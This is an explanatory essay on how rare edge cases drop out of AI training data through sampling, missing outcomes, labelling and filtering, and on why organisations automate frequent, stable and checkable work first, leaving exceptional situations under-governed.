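# Why training data underrepresents edge cases and how that leaves exceptional situations under-governed

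## What an edge case is and how rare cases can carry most of the harm

An edge case is a situation that a system rarely encounters and that calls for a different response than common cases do. Engineers have long used the term for conditions at the limits of a design. Edge cases matter for artificial intelligence because most current systems learn from examples, and rare situations provide few of them.

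Suppose a benefits office automates its payments and stops paying anyone the civil register lists as dead. A claimant whom the register wrongly lists as dead is an edge case. For her, this is an exceptional situation, because the usual rule gives the wrong result. A claimant from the smallest village in the county is also rare, but she isn't an edge case, because she needs the same treatment as everyone else.

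Cases similar enough to need the same handling form a case type. A few common types, called the head, usually account for much of what a system encounters. The long tail is the many types that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. Frequencies often roughly follow a power law, in which a type's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank. In the simplest version, the second most common type occurs half as often as the most common one, and the 1,000th occurs one-thousandth as often. With 10,000 types, the top ten then make up about 30% of all cases and the top hundred 53%. The other 9,900 types share the remaining 47%, each accounting for at most about one case in a thousand.

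*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the facts in web text as following roughly this pattern. Real use also consists of a few common tasks and many rare ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in a sample of conversations, of which the ten most common made up 24%. In a later survey, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top ten's share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, partly because coding work had moved to another product.

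The number of different kinds of surprise can matter more than how often surprises occur overall. Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, compared two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing will show each about ten times, so engineers can hope to fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and the same testing will show about 1% of them. Fixing those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

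### Rare in use, rare in the data

Engineers do not agree on what counts as an edge case. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no unified definition in the driving literature and no numerical threshold for "rare". *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, defines a corner case as any input that makes an AI component behave unexpectedly or incorrectly, whether or not the input is rare. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, counts anything that is missing or under-represented in the training data, and adds that a sound vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case.

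These definitions suit an engineer deciding what to fix next. They are less useful for finding out whether rare cases cause trouble, because if an edge case is whatever the system gets wrong, systems will do badly on edge cases by definition. Defining edge cases by how rarely they occur in use leaves the question open, and some evidence then counts against rarity as the explanation for failures. Tech Brew (2026) noted that many robotaxi incidents happen in fairly common situations, such as driving near school buses. A school bus can still be an edge case under Koopman's definition if the training data included too few of them, but under a definition based on use, it is an ordinary thing that the cars handled badly.

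Rarity in the data deserves its own term. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an observation with a probability close to zero under the training data:

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

Here x is what the sensor records, y is the correct label, and P_D is the distribution of the examples in the training set D. The unusual feature may be confined to part of the image, such as an unknown animal in a familiar street, or it may affect the whole image, such as fog over familiar objects. Both can also occur together. Under this definition, whether something is a corner case depends on the dataset, so fog stops being one once developers add foggy images.

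In one test by Schmidt and colleagues, a model performed worse on images further from its training data, though distance from the data does not necessarily mean danger. The model had learned from street images without bad weather and was tested on three densities of artificial fog. A detector that measured how far an image lay from the training data separated the thickest fog from clear scenes almost perfectly (0.985, where 0.5 is chance) but the lightest fog poorly (0.678). The model also labelled scenes less accurately in the thickest fog, scoring 51.9 compared with 58.8 in the lightest. The test covered only three fog levels on one dataset, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

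A case may be absent from the data even though everyone knows it exists. In Koopman's example, the records of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly contain no grand prize, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. Developers can write such a case down, simulate it or make a rule for it, but they cannot do this for cases that nobody foresaw, and new ones keep appearing. Rahmani and colleagues mention the electric scooter, which was an edge case for automated cars when it first appeared on the streets. More data will not remove some other dangers. The training set may include many examples of a child stepping out from behind a parked car, but the situation remains dangerous because the car cannot see the child in time and has to slow down beforehand.

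A case can be rare because one value is extreme or because ordinary values combine in an unusual way. BSI, the British standards body, defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value (*Edge case*, 2022) and a corner case as a rare combination of two or more values (*Corner case*, 2020). In practice writers use the terms interchangeably, and Schmidt and colleagues' definition counts both as corner cases if the data lack them. Combinations are the harder problem. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination of them.

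Such combinations multiply quickly. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a failure, and counts a trillion places where something could go wrong. That figure includes the same six subsystems many times over. Counting each set once gives about 1.2 billion, still far more than anyone could fix one at a time. A commenter on the essay fairly objected that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely, so the argument also depends on the combined probability of the tail.

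### Three distributions

Each type of case accounts for some share of the training data, the system's use and the total harm. These three shares can differ widely, but people discussing rare cases often confuse them.

Training data doesn't match how people use language models, even for common requests. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) compared the most prominent sites in a widely used web crawl with logs of real ChatGPT conversations. Sexual content made up less than 1% of the sites, while sexual role-play made up 12% of the logged interactions. Creative writing was also poorly represented in the web data. More broadly, *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that people use language models mostly through chat, whereas most web text is not conversation. Developers can correct for these gaps by changing the mix of training data, so a finished model doesn't necessarily have them. Web text can also overrepresent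 rare events, since people write about some of them far more often than they happen.

The way people use a model also changes over the year, while its training set stays fixed once its developers close it. A type of request that looks rare over a year may be routine for a week. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report on how people use Claude that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

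How often errors occur does not show how much harm they do. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the answers of 21 language models on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, were both wrong on 58.6% of the questions. In the upper part of the scale, each further point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. When language models did the grading, Wang found 31 pairs of models, out of 210, with similar error rates but clearly different distributions of severe errors. With human grading the count was 85, but the raters saw only 519 answers, from 15 of the models. Several of Wang's preregistered checks failed, including one in which a coarser scale changed the ranking. It is plausible that models with equal error rates can differ in the severity of their errors,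 but the exact numbers are uncertain. AI agents take actions as well as giving answers, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 75% of the 65 unsafe actions in an audit were irreversible.

### Expected harm

A short formula connects the three quantities that decide where harm falls. For each case type k, let f be its share of use, e the system's error rate on it and c the average cost of an error. Then

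expected harm per case = Σₖ fₖ × eₖ × cₖ

A case's share of the training data affects the sum only through the error rate, e, if thin data lead to more errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a simpler formula from the older literature on engineering risk, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

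Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases. Routine cases make up 99% of them, and the system gets 0.5% of these wrong, with each error causing 1 unit of harm. Exceptional cases make up the other 1%, and the system gets 20% of these wrong, with each error causing 50 units of harm.

| | Cases | Error rate | Errors | Cost per error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,000 | 0.5% | 495 | 1 | 495 |
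| Exceptional | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.7% | 695 | | 10,495 |

The system is 99.3% accurate, and the exceptional cases cause about 95% of the harm. Halving the routine errors would add about 0.25 points of accuracy and remove about 2% of the harm, while halving the exceptional errors would add 0.1 points and remove about 48%. A team judged on accuracy will therefore work on the routine cases, which is the right choice by that measure. Exceptional cases are usually harder to find and fix, but here halving their errors could take twenty times the effort and still remove as much harm per hour of work.

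The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that each exceptional error does 50 units of harm. At about 2.5 units, exceptional and routine cases would do equal harm. Rabanser and colleagues weight a severe violation at only four times a mild one, and on that scale exceptional cases would cause 62% of the harm. At 50 units, even if the system were as accurate on exceptional cases as on routine ones, they would cause about a third of the harm while making up 1% of the cases.

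Real models also rank differently when errors are weighted by their consequences. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, each with its own estimate of how serious an error would be. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini scored higher on utility, 0.82 against 0.73. Much of its lead came from declining questions that had no proper answer. The ranking may not carry over to another mix of cases, because the designers chose to make such questions half of the test and language models supplied the estimates of how serious each error would be.

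Lei and colleagues also work out when a system should decline to answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and an unnecessary refusal −R, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least (L − R)/(1 + L). With L at 50 and R at 2, the threshold is 94%. The imaginary system above is right on 80% of exceptional cases, so it should escalate them, meaning pass them to a person with authority to decide. Escalation helps only if the system can recognise exceptional cases.

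The formula gives each case type an average cost, but for some kinds of loss even the average is misleading. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes an insurer whose largest claims grow so fast with rarity that the expected loss is infinite, even though every claim is finite. Preventing the fires that happen every year or every ten years would leave the expected loss infinite. Commenters objected that real insurers cap their liability, and the essay's author agreed that in practice the trouble mostly comes from many unrelated rare events, each with a limited cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) projects that losses from AI agents could nonetheless become heavy-tailed, with a few severe events dominating the expected loss, if nobody makes much effort to control them. This exposure to severe failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing is called tail risk.

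### What under-governed means

A situation is under-governed when no test, reviewer or rule effectively settles what the system should do in it and checks that the system does it. In the benefits office, the test set may contain no living claimant whom the register lists as dead. The clerk who approves the day's stopped payments sees nothing unusual in the claimant's entry, and the regulations require the office to trust the register. The office has many safeguards, but none of them catches this error. In a related argument based on a literature review, Badhe and colleagues say that current evaluation obscures behaviour in the tail and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for rare but serious failures.

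Rarity alone does not leave a situation under-governed. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which makes an extremely rare event central to the rules.

The argument that sparse training data leaves exceptional situations under-governed depends on several claims, any one of which could be false. A model may handle cases well even if it has rarely seen them, or it may often get them wrong but do little harm because a clerk catches the mistakes.

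1. Organisations automate frequent, stable and measurable cases first. Projects that began with the irregular cases would count against this.
2. Rare cases are scarcer in the training data than their share of use or of harm would warrant. For events that people over-report, this is false.
3. Models make more errors on case types they have seen seldom or never. Equal error rates in the head and the tail would refute it.
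4. Standard tests miss those errors, because the tests contain few rare cases and report one average over all of them.
5. Human reviewers do not catch most of what the tests miss.
6. The rules give the people affected no working way to have the result corrected.
7. The remaining errors cost enough to make up a large part of the total harm. To check this, someone has to estimate the frequency, the error rate and the cost for each case type, and the cost is usually the hardest of the three to obtain.

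## Why organisations automate frequent, stable and measurable cases first

An organisation rarely automates all of its work at once, so it has to choose where to start. The choice depends largely on how often a type of case occurs, how long it stays the same and how easily people can tell whether the result is right. These criteria are reasonable, but they tend to put unusual cases last.

### Frequency

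The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst observes in *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining* that 20% of the paths that cases take through an organisation often account for 80% of the cases. The remaining 20% of cases are spread across the other 80% of paths, and people usually handle them by hand and spend longer on each. Van der Aalst and two colleagues had earlier called this pattern the long tail of work. The simple power law described earlier gives a similar split, with the 2,000 most common of its 10,000 types making up about 84% of cases.

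Suppose that automating one case type costs 50,000, that the software then costs 10,000 a year to maintain, and that each case it handles saves 5. The time needed to recover the cost is

payback in years = 50,000 / (5 × cases per year − 10,000)

At 20,000 cases a year, the software saves 100,000 a year, or 90,000 after maintenance, and pays for itself in about seven months. At 500 cases a year, it saves only 2,500, which never covers the 10,000 annual maintenance cost. Automating any type of case that occurs 2,000 times a year or fewer loses money, however long the software runs.

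Since rare cases take people longer, automating one should save more than 5. But at 500 cases a year, the organisation would have to save about 53 per case to recover the cost within three years. The calculation also leaves out the harm errors do to anyone outside the organisation, so a case type can cause much of the total harm without being given higher priority for automation.

Van der Aalst argues that companies should build the most frequent, standard work into their main information systems and leave the rarest to people. The rarest work occurs too seldom for software to learn what people do, and it may depend on context that no system records. For routine work in between, which is too rare to justify changing the main systems, companies use robotic process automation, which he calls "the poor man's workflow management solution" in *Process Mining and RPA*. This software operates other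 programs through their screens, as an employee would.

The 80/20 split is a rule of thumb, and whether it appears depends on how people group the cases. In one of van der Aalst's examples, each of 14,992 cases followed a unique sequence of steps, so no type was more common than any other. After he removed the infrequent steps from the records, four sequences covered 80% of the cases. Such filtering helps organisations find work worth automating, but it can also make an exceptional case look routine. In a smaller example of 100 cases, 65 follow the most common sequence and ten others add one rare step to it. After filtering, the records show 75 identical cases. The removed step could have been an important one, such as a phone call to a claimant whom the register lists as dead.

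The British government put its most heavily used services first. *Action 5* of its 2012 digital strategy required departments to redesign every service that handled over 100,000 transactions a year. Several departments, including the Law Officers' departments and the Department for International Development, replied that they had no such services. The government also chose 25 of its highest-volume services as models for the rest. In 2021, the Government Digital Service's *Our strategy for 2021-2024* described a "long tail" of paper forms, which people still had to print, complete and post to adopt a child, sponsor a visa applicant or use more than 3,000 other services.

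Later plans also began with a short list of services. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Making government services more efficient* (2023) repeated a commitment to bring at least 50 of the government's "top 75" services up to a "great" standard by 2025. A government review, *State of digital government*, found that 47% of central government services still lacked a digital pathway. Putting a form online is usually a necessary step towards automating the decision, because software needs the application as data.

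### Stability

The payback calculation assumes that the work stays the same for long enough to recover the cost. If new laws or products change a case type so much that the software needs rebuilding every L years, automation pays only when

cases per year > (50,000 / L + 10,000) / 5

| Time between rebuilds | Cases per year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 4,000 |
| 3 years | about 5,300 |
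| 1 year | 12,000 |
| 6 months | 22,000 |

Automating the type with 20,000 cases a year loses money if it changes every six months, despite the high volume. The table shows this effect at its strongest because it assumes a complete rebuild after each change, while most changes need only a repair. Its figures are calculated rather than measured in organisations, but companies that sell automation give similar advice. According to van der Aalst, Celonis, a company that analyses business processes, helps its clients look for work that is "scalable, repetitive and standardized" and then watch for changes once the software robots are running.

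An organisation's own plans can change too. The British education department awarded a contract for a school performance data programme in 2013 and reduced its scope the next year, citing changed priorities.

Change is also harder to notice in a rare type of case. Staff may spot a fault by the evening in a type that occurs 50 times a day, but a type that occurs ten times a year can change between one case and the next.

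### Measurability

Software can handle a frequent, stable type of case and still get it wrong, so an organisation also needs a way to check the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat checking as a separate cost. They call a task measurable if people can reduce its outcome to a metric, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the simpler version of their model,

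cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of automating the task, and K combines computing power with the recorded knowledge available to the software. In the second formula, w is the checker's pay, t is the time until the right answer becomes known, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code will not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was sound. In the model, a long wait makes checking more expensive even if the check itself takes minutes, because someone remains responsible for the result in the meantime.

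AI agents take over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People can check the agents' work when the cost of checking fits the organisation's budget for it. These two thresholds produce four regimes, shown here with invented shares.

| Regime | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Low | Affordable | 35% |
| Runaway risk zone | Low | Unaffordable | 25% |
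| Human artisan zone | High | Affordable | 15% |
| Pure tacit zone | High | Unaffordable | 25% |

In this example, agents can do 60% of the tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the difference of 10 percentage points the measurability gap. They acknowledge that this gap understates the problem, because some of the tasks people can afford to check are ones agents cannot yet do cheaply. The tasks that agents could do cheaply but nobody could afford to check make up 25% of the total.

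More computing power reduces the cost of automation but not the cost of human checking, so the model predicts that the gap will widen. Hiring better checkers may not close it, because experts' pay can rise faster than their speed. Catalini and colleagues also expect people to lose practice as machines take over routine work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents another theoretical model, in which more thorough checks cost more. A quick look catches the obvious errors, but finding the others may require redoing the work or asking a specialist.

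Catalini and colleagues' formulas do not include how often a case occurs. Rare cases are probably still expensive to check, since few people have experience of them and errors can go unnoticed for a long time. The claimant whom the register wrongly lists as dead, for example, has to notice the missing payment and persuade someone to investigate. Experts who resolve such cases leave records, which in the model make similar cases cheaper to automate later, but these records accumulate slowly for a type of case that comes up once a year.

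All of this is theory, because Catalini and colleagues work out what follows from assumed cost curves and do not estimate how many real tasks fall into each regime. They do note that the first widely used AI products made text, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

The British programme's 25 model services included two welfare benefits, Carer's Allowance and Personal Independence Payment, each with over 100,000 transactions a year. A first online version of Carer's Allowance went live in October 2013. Personal Independence Payment was still in early research in late 2014, and the UK government described it as unusual because it depended on face-to-face meetings between claimants and health professionals. Other things may have caused the delay, but high volume alone did not make the service easy to digitise.

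### Training on checkable tasks

Measurability also affects what AI systems become good at. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program can grade the attempts, for example by running tests on code, developers can score huge numbers of them cheaply. For other tasks they need human judges, who cost more, or another model, which may judge badly.

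*VeriCUA* (2026) describes an automatic checker for agents that operate a computer, intended mainly for filtering their attempts and assigning rewards. The checker searches the recording of each attempt for evidence that the agent met each requirement, and gives no verdict on a requirement if it finds no evidence. Developers who trained only on attempts with full verdicts would therefore exclude tasks that leave no evidence in the recording.

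A checker's verdict can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the checkers built into existing benchmarks with a stronger one. The built-in checkers passed more than 20% of the attempts that the stronger one marked as failures, so training on their verdicts would reward some failures.

Some checkable tasks are uncommon, however. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats novelty and checkability as separate dimensions. An agent writing a new kind of algorithm can use tests to correct its mistakes, while a person still has to review a standard report that no program can grade. Training on checkable tasks can therefore help with very unusual problems, particularly in mathematics.

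Even there, some of the hardest cases go to people. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check. AI auditors correct simple mistakes and pass harder ones, such as an assumption the original text never stated, to an expert. This kind of training probably helps less with exceptional situations in a benefits office, because the right answer may depend on facts that are not in the file.

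### Whether checking has kept pace

Van der Aalst's judgement that it is "pointless" to try to automate the rarest work no longer holds up well, because a general-purpose model can attempt a new type of case from written instructions, often with no new software. If this reduces the cost of adding a type from 50,000 to 1,000 and yearly maintenance from 10,000 to 200, a type with 500 cases a year pays for itself in about five months. The ten most common tasks make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's usage figures, which is consistent with use spreading to rarer tasks, though that was not the only cause.

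The five-month payback period excludes the cost of checking. If an employee checks every case at a cost of 4, the saving per case falls from 5 to 1 and payback takes more than three years, almost eight times as long as without checks. Testing the system on a case type in advance has a fixed cost, which again favours common types. A test that costs 5,000 to prepare adds 0.25 per case in the first year for a type with 20,000 cases and 10 per case for a type with 500. Cheap automation can therefore extend the system to rare types that are too expensive to test.

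*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument, that agents often reduce the cost of assembling work more than the cost of defending it. Better evaluation tools would weaken this effect, and these tools are improving. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an AI checker scored 0.94 for precision and 0.97 for recall, both measures of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and cost 23% less than the strongest competing checker.

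Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. They assume a large penalty for this in their model but do not measure it. If they are right, the shared errors would plausibly be most common in cases that are rare in both systems' training data. They also expect organisations that keep human checkers to resort to checking only a sample. A random sample of 1% has about a 60% chance of missing every case of a type that occurs 50 times.

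The best measurements come from software development, where code review leaves a public record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools increased the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. The paper attributes the difference to human bottlenecks, including review. If so, much of the extra code waited for people, which is some evidence against the prediction that organisations will skip the checks.

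*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Among changes with no detectable AI use, about 80% were reviewed by someone other than the change's author, both in early 2024 and in the first half of 2026. The rate for changes with AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Reviews may still have become less thorough, even where the share of changes reviewed held steady.

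Over the same period, human comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier rate for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes had the least review. Their review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%, or to 40% in projects active throughout the period. Fewer comments per line could mean less attention, or cleaner or wordier code.

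Other studies of GitHub disagree about the trend. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. It also found that AI-written changes receive either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer.

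These studies do not report rare cases separately, so review could be adequate on average while unusual changes get too little of it. Software is also easier to check than most work, because compilers and automated tests catch many errors before a person looks. A benefits office has no equivalent check to catch a payment it wrongly stopped. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

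## How rare cases drop out of the data before training

Once an organisation has chosen the work to automate, someone has to sample cases for the system to learn from, record how they turned out, label them and clean the data. Rare cases can drop out at each of these steps, and others stay in the data under the wrong label, which is probably worse.

### Sampling

Suppose a case type makes up one case in a million. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains no example of it is

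P(absent) = (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

If a type of case occurs once in a million, a sample of 500,000 examples has about a 61% chance of containing none. Lowering that chance to 5% requires 3 million examples, and having a 95% chance of collecting at least ten cases requires nearly 16 million. If there are 1,000 such types, a sample of 500,000 will lack about 607 of them. The combined frequency of all absent types is called the missing mass, and it equals the probability that the next case is of a type the data do not contain.

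However, random sampling preserves the share of rare cases on average. In the 39% of samples that include the type, even a single example among 500,000 is twice its true share, which offsets the samples with none. Chance can therefore explain why a particular rare type is absent, but if rare types as a group are scarcer in the data than in use, something must be removing them selectively.

Rare cases can be missing from the data because of where and when it was collected. A fleet of cars that records only in dry weather will never record an icy road, however far it drives.

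### Missing outcomes

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan. This is the selective labels problem, which D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes to the data coming from the same decision system people want to improve. The same problem arises with bail because, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains, nobody can observe whether a defendant would have missed a court date unless a judge releases them. In medicine, a diagnosis may exist only for patients whom a doctor sent for testing.

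The gap affects some unusual cases much more than others. The lender's records include people who looked reliable and defaulted, but nobody who looked unreliable and would have repaid. The usual rule gives the wrong result for the second group, and the records contain no sign of the error.

Training a model on such records can make the gap permanent, because the model then decides whose outcomes the next dataset will include. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which every model in a certain range accepts only one kind of person, all of whom have good outcomes. The new data include only these people, so they give the developers no reason to change the model.

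Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be accepted. If the lender accepts one in 50 applicants of a certain kind, each one it accepts counts as 50. But the method needs at least a few acceptances, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom human experts always screen out never enter the labelled data. The correction can also fail if the decision depended on something nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court.

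In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, or 57%, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another condition such as organ failure intervened. Developers have sometimes labelled all such patients as poor outcomes, including any who would have recovered against expectations. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

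Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five clinical experts for each of these patients. Several models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave substantially different estimates for the others, a difference that a test limited to known outcomes would have missed. The experts' estimates are also guesses, so they cannot show which model was right.

If the claimant whom the register wrongly lists as dead never complains, the benefits office's file won't record the error. The case will look like a success, because the file will show a dead person whose payments stopped on time.

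### Records made in an emergency

Emergencies can also leave gaps in records, because the people who keep them are busy with the patient. *Critically deviating vital signs among patients with non-specific diagnoses* (Sørensen, Søvsø and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 41,539 Danish ambulance patients who later received only a vague diagnosis in hospital. Crews did not record at least one vital sign for 16.3% of them. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, these patients' odds of dying within 30 days were about 15 times those of patients with normal readings, compared with about 10 times for patients with complete but abnormal readings.

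This fits the idea that records are worst when patients are sickest, but the study did not establish why the readings were missing. Patients with complete and critically abnormal readings had a much higher risk still, so crews do document many severe cases.

Evidence from Norway is also mixed. In *A retrospective quality assessment of pre-hospital emergency medical documentation*, Staff and Søvik (2011) tried to collect the ambulance records of 189 road accidents. They could not retrieve 25% of the ground ambulance records or 11% of the air ambulance records. Air ambulances generally go to the more serious accidents, so severity alone does not explain the losses. Their crews usually include a doctor, which may help explain why fewer of their records were missing.

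Rare cases can also have incomplete records. Shinohara, Muguruma and colleagues (2022), in *The association between age and vital signs documentation of trauma patients*, note that ambulance crews seldom treat severely injured children and that earlier studies found children's vital signs sometimes missing from the record. Training data limited to complete records would then include even fewer such children than the crews treat.

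### Labelling

Many systems also need people to label the examples, for instance by drawing a box around each pedestrian in a street image. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about this work, from six companies and four research organisations in automated driving. Problems in covering edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

Some of these problems begin with the instructions. One set of guidelines left it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators can also disagree about what it means to mark only the visible parts of an object. Teams often revise the guidelines after annotators run into a gap, so the same object can have different labels in earlier and later batches.

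Limited money and time add to the difficulty. Two interviewees reported that annotators skip edge cases to meet quotas. One team could label only 20% of the data it had collected, and another had cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. One participant estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling correctly the first time.

The interviews explain well how edge cases get lost, but they do not measure how many. The figure of 16 out of 19 is less striking than it looks, because Saeeda and colleagues define edge cases as rare or ambiguous scenarios that are hard to label consistently, which almost guarantees trouble with labelling them.

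When annotators disagree, developers often take the majority label. This works well if most annotators are right. Suppose each of five annotators has a 90% chance of labelling a common object correctly. The majority is right 99% of the time. Now suppose that only 30% of annotators recognise a rare object, such as a construction worker directing traffic. The majority is right 16% of the time, which makes voting roughly half as accurate as a single annotator. When the majority is wrong, voting also discards any correct labels, which the developers could have used to spot the problem.

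Shen and colleagues write that such methods usually assume each label is a noisy observation of one true answer. In their cardiac cases, the experts' disagreement may instead reflect real uncertainty about what would have happened. They therefore turned the experts' answers into probabilities rather than forcing each patient into one category. Matching the experts more closely generally made their model less accurate on the patients with known outcomes.

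### Cleaning

Before training, developers usually remove records that look wrong, but valid records of rare cases often look wrong too. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a review of how models memorise data, cites the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's result that, during training, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. Someone who investigates the case may be able to tell them apart, but that takes time.

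Suppose a dataset of a million records contains 10,000 errors and 1,000 valid but unusual cases, and a cleaning rule removes 90% of both. Of the 9,900 deleted records, 91% are errors, so anyone who checks a sample of the deletions will conclude that the rule works well. The rule shrinks the dataset by less than 1%, but it removes 900 of the 1,000 unusual cases.

Developers of language models filter far more heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that a widely used set of filters kept 2.1% of the text in a sample of the web.

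The early filters were crude. The filter for C4, a dataset built from a 2019 web crawl, deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the deleted pages in a sample were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted.

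In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, an early large language model, which scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, and it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 percentage points lower. People often describe their own exceptional situations in the first person, so even this small penalty could exclude accounts that score near the cut-off.

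These dialect studies are useful because they measure what filters do to uncommon text, although a dialect is not an edge case in itself, since most of its speakers need the same answers as everyone else. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 newer filters and found a similar pattern, with 13 more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English.

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may contribute more to the shortage than filters do, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. The dialect made up only 0.11% of C4's pages before the word list removed any, and 0.07% afterwards. The 42% figure is also rough, because Deas and colleagues found that the classifier both they and Dodge and colleagues used to identify the dialect is imprecise. Human annotators saw the dialect's features in only 23% to 45% of the texts they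 checked, depending on the classifier's confidence. Some of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

Rejected text also contains little-known facts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (*Blind Men and the Elephant*, 2026) searched pages that a standard quality filter had discarded and wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions. The three strongest each gave at least one account on more than 97%.

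These results do not show that filtering erased the facts, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if reliable sources outside the rejected pages supported both answers. That rule excluded anything recorded only in the rejected pages. Models more often gave both accounts when the less common one appeared in more documents. It seems plausible that filtering removes the less common account of a story more often than it removes the story entirely, though some of those accounts may be mistaken.

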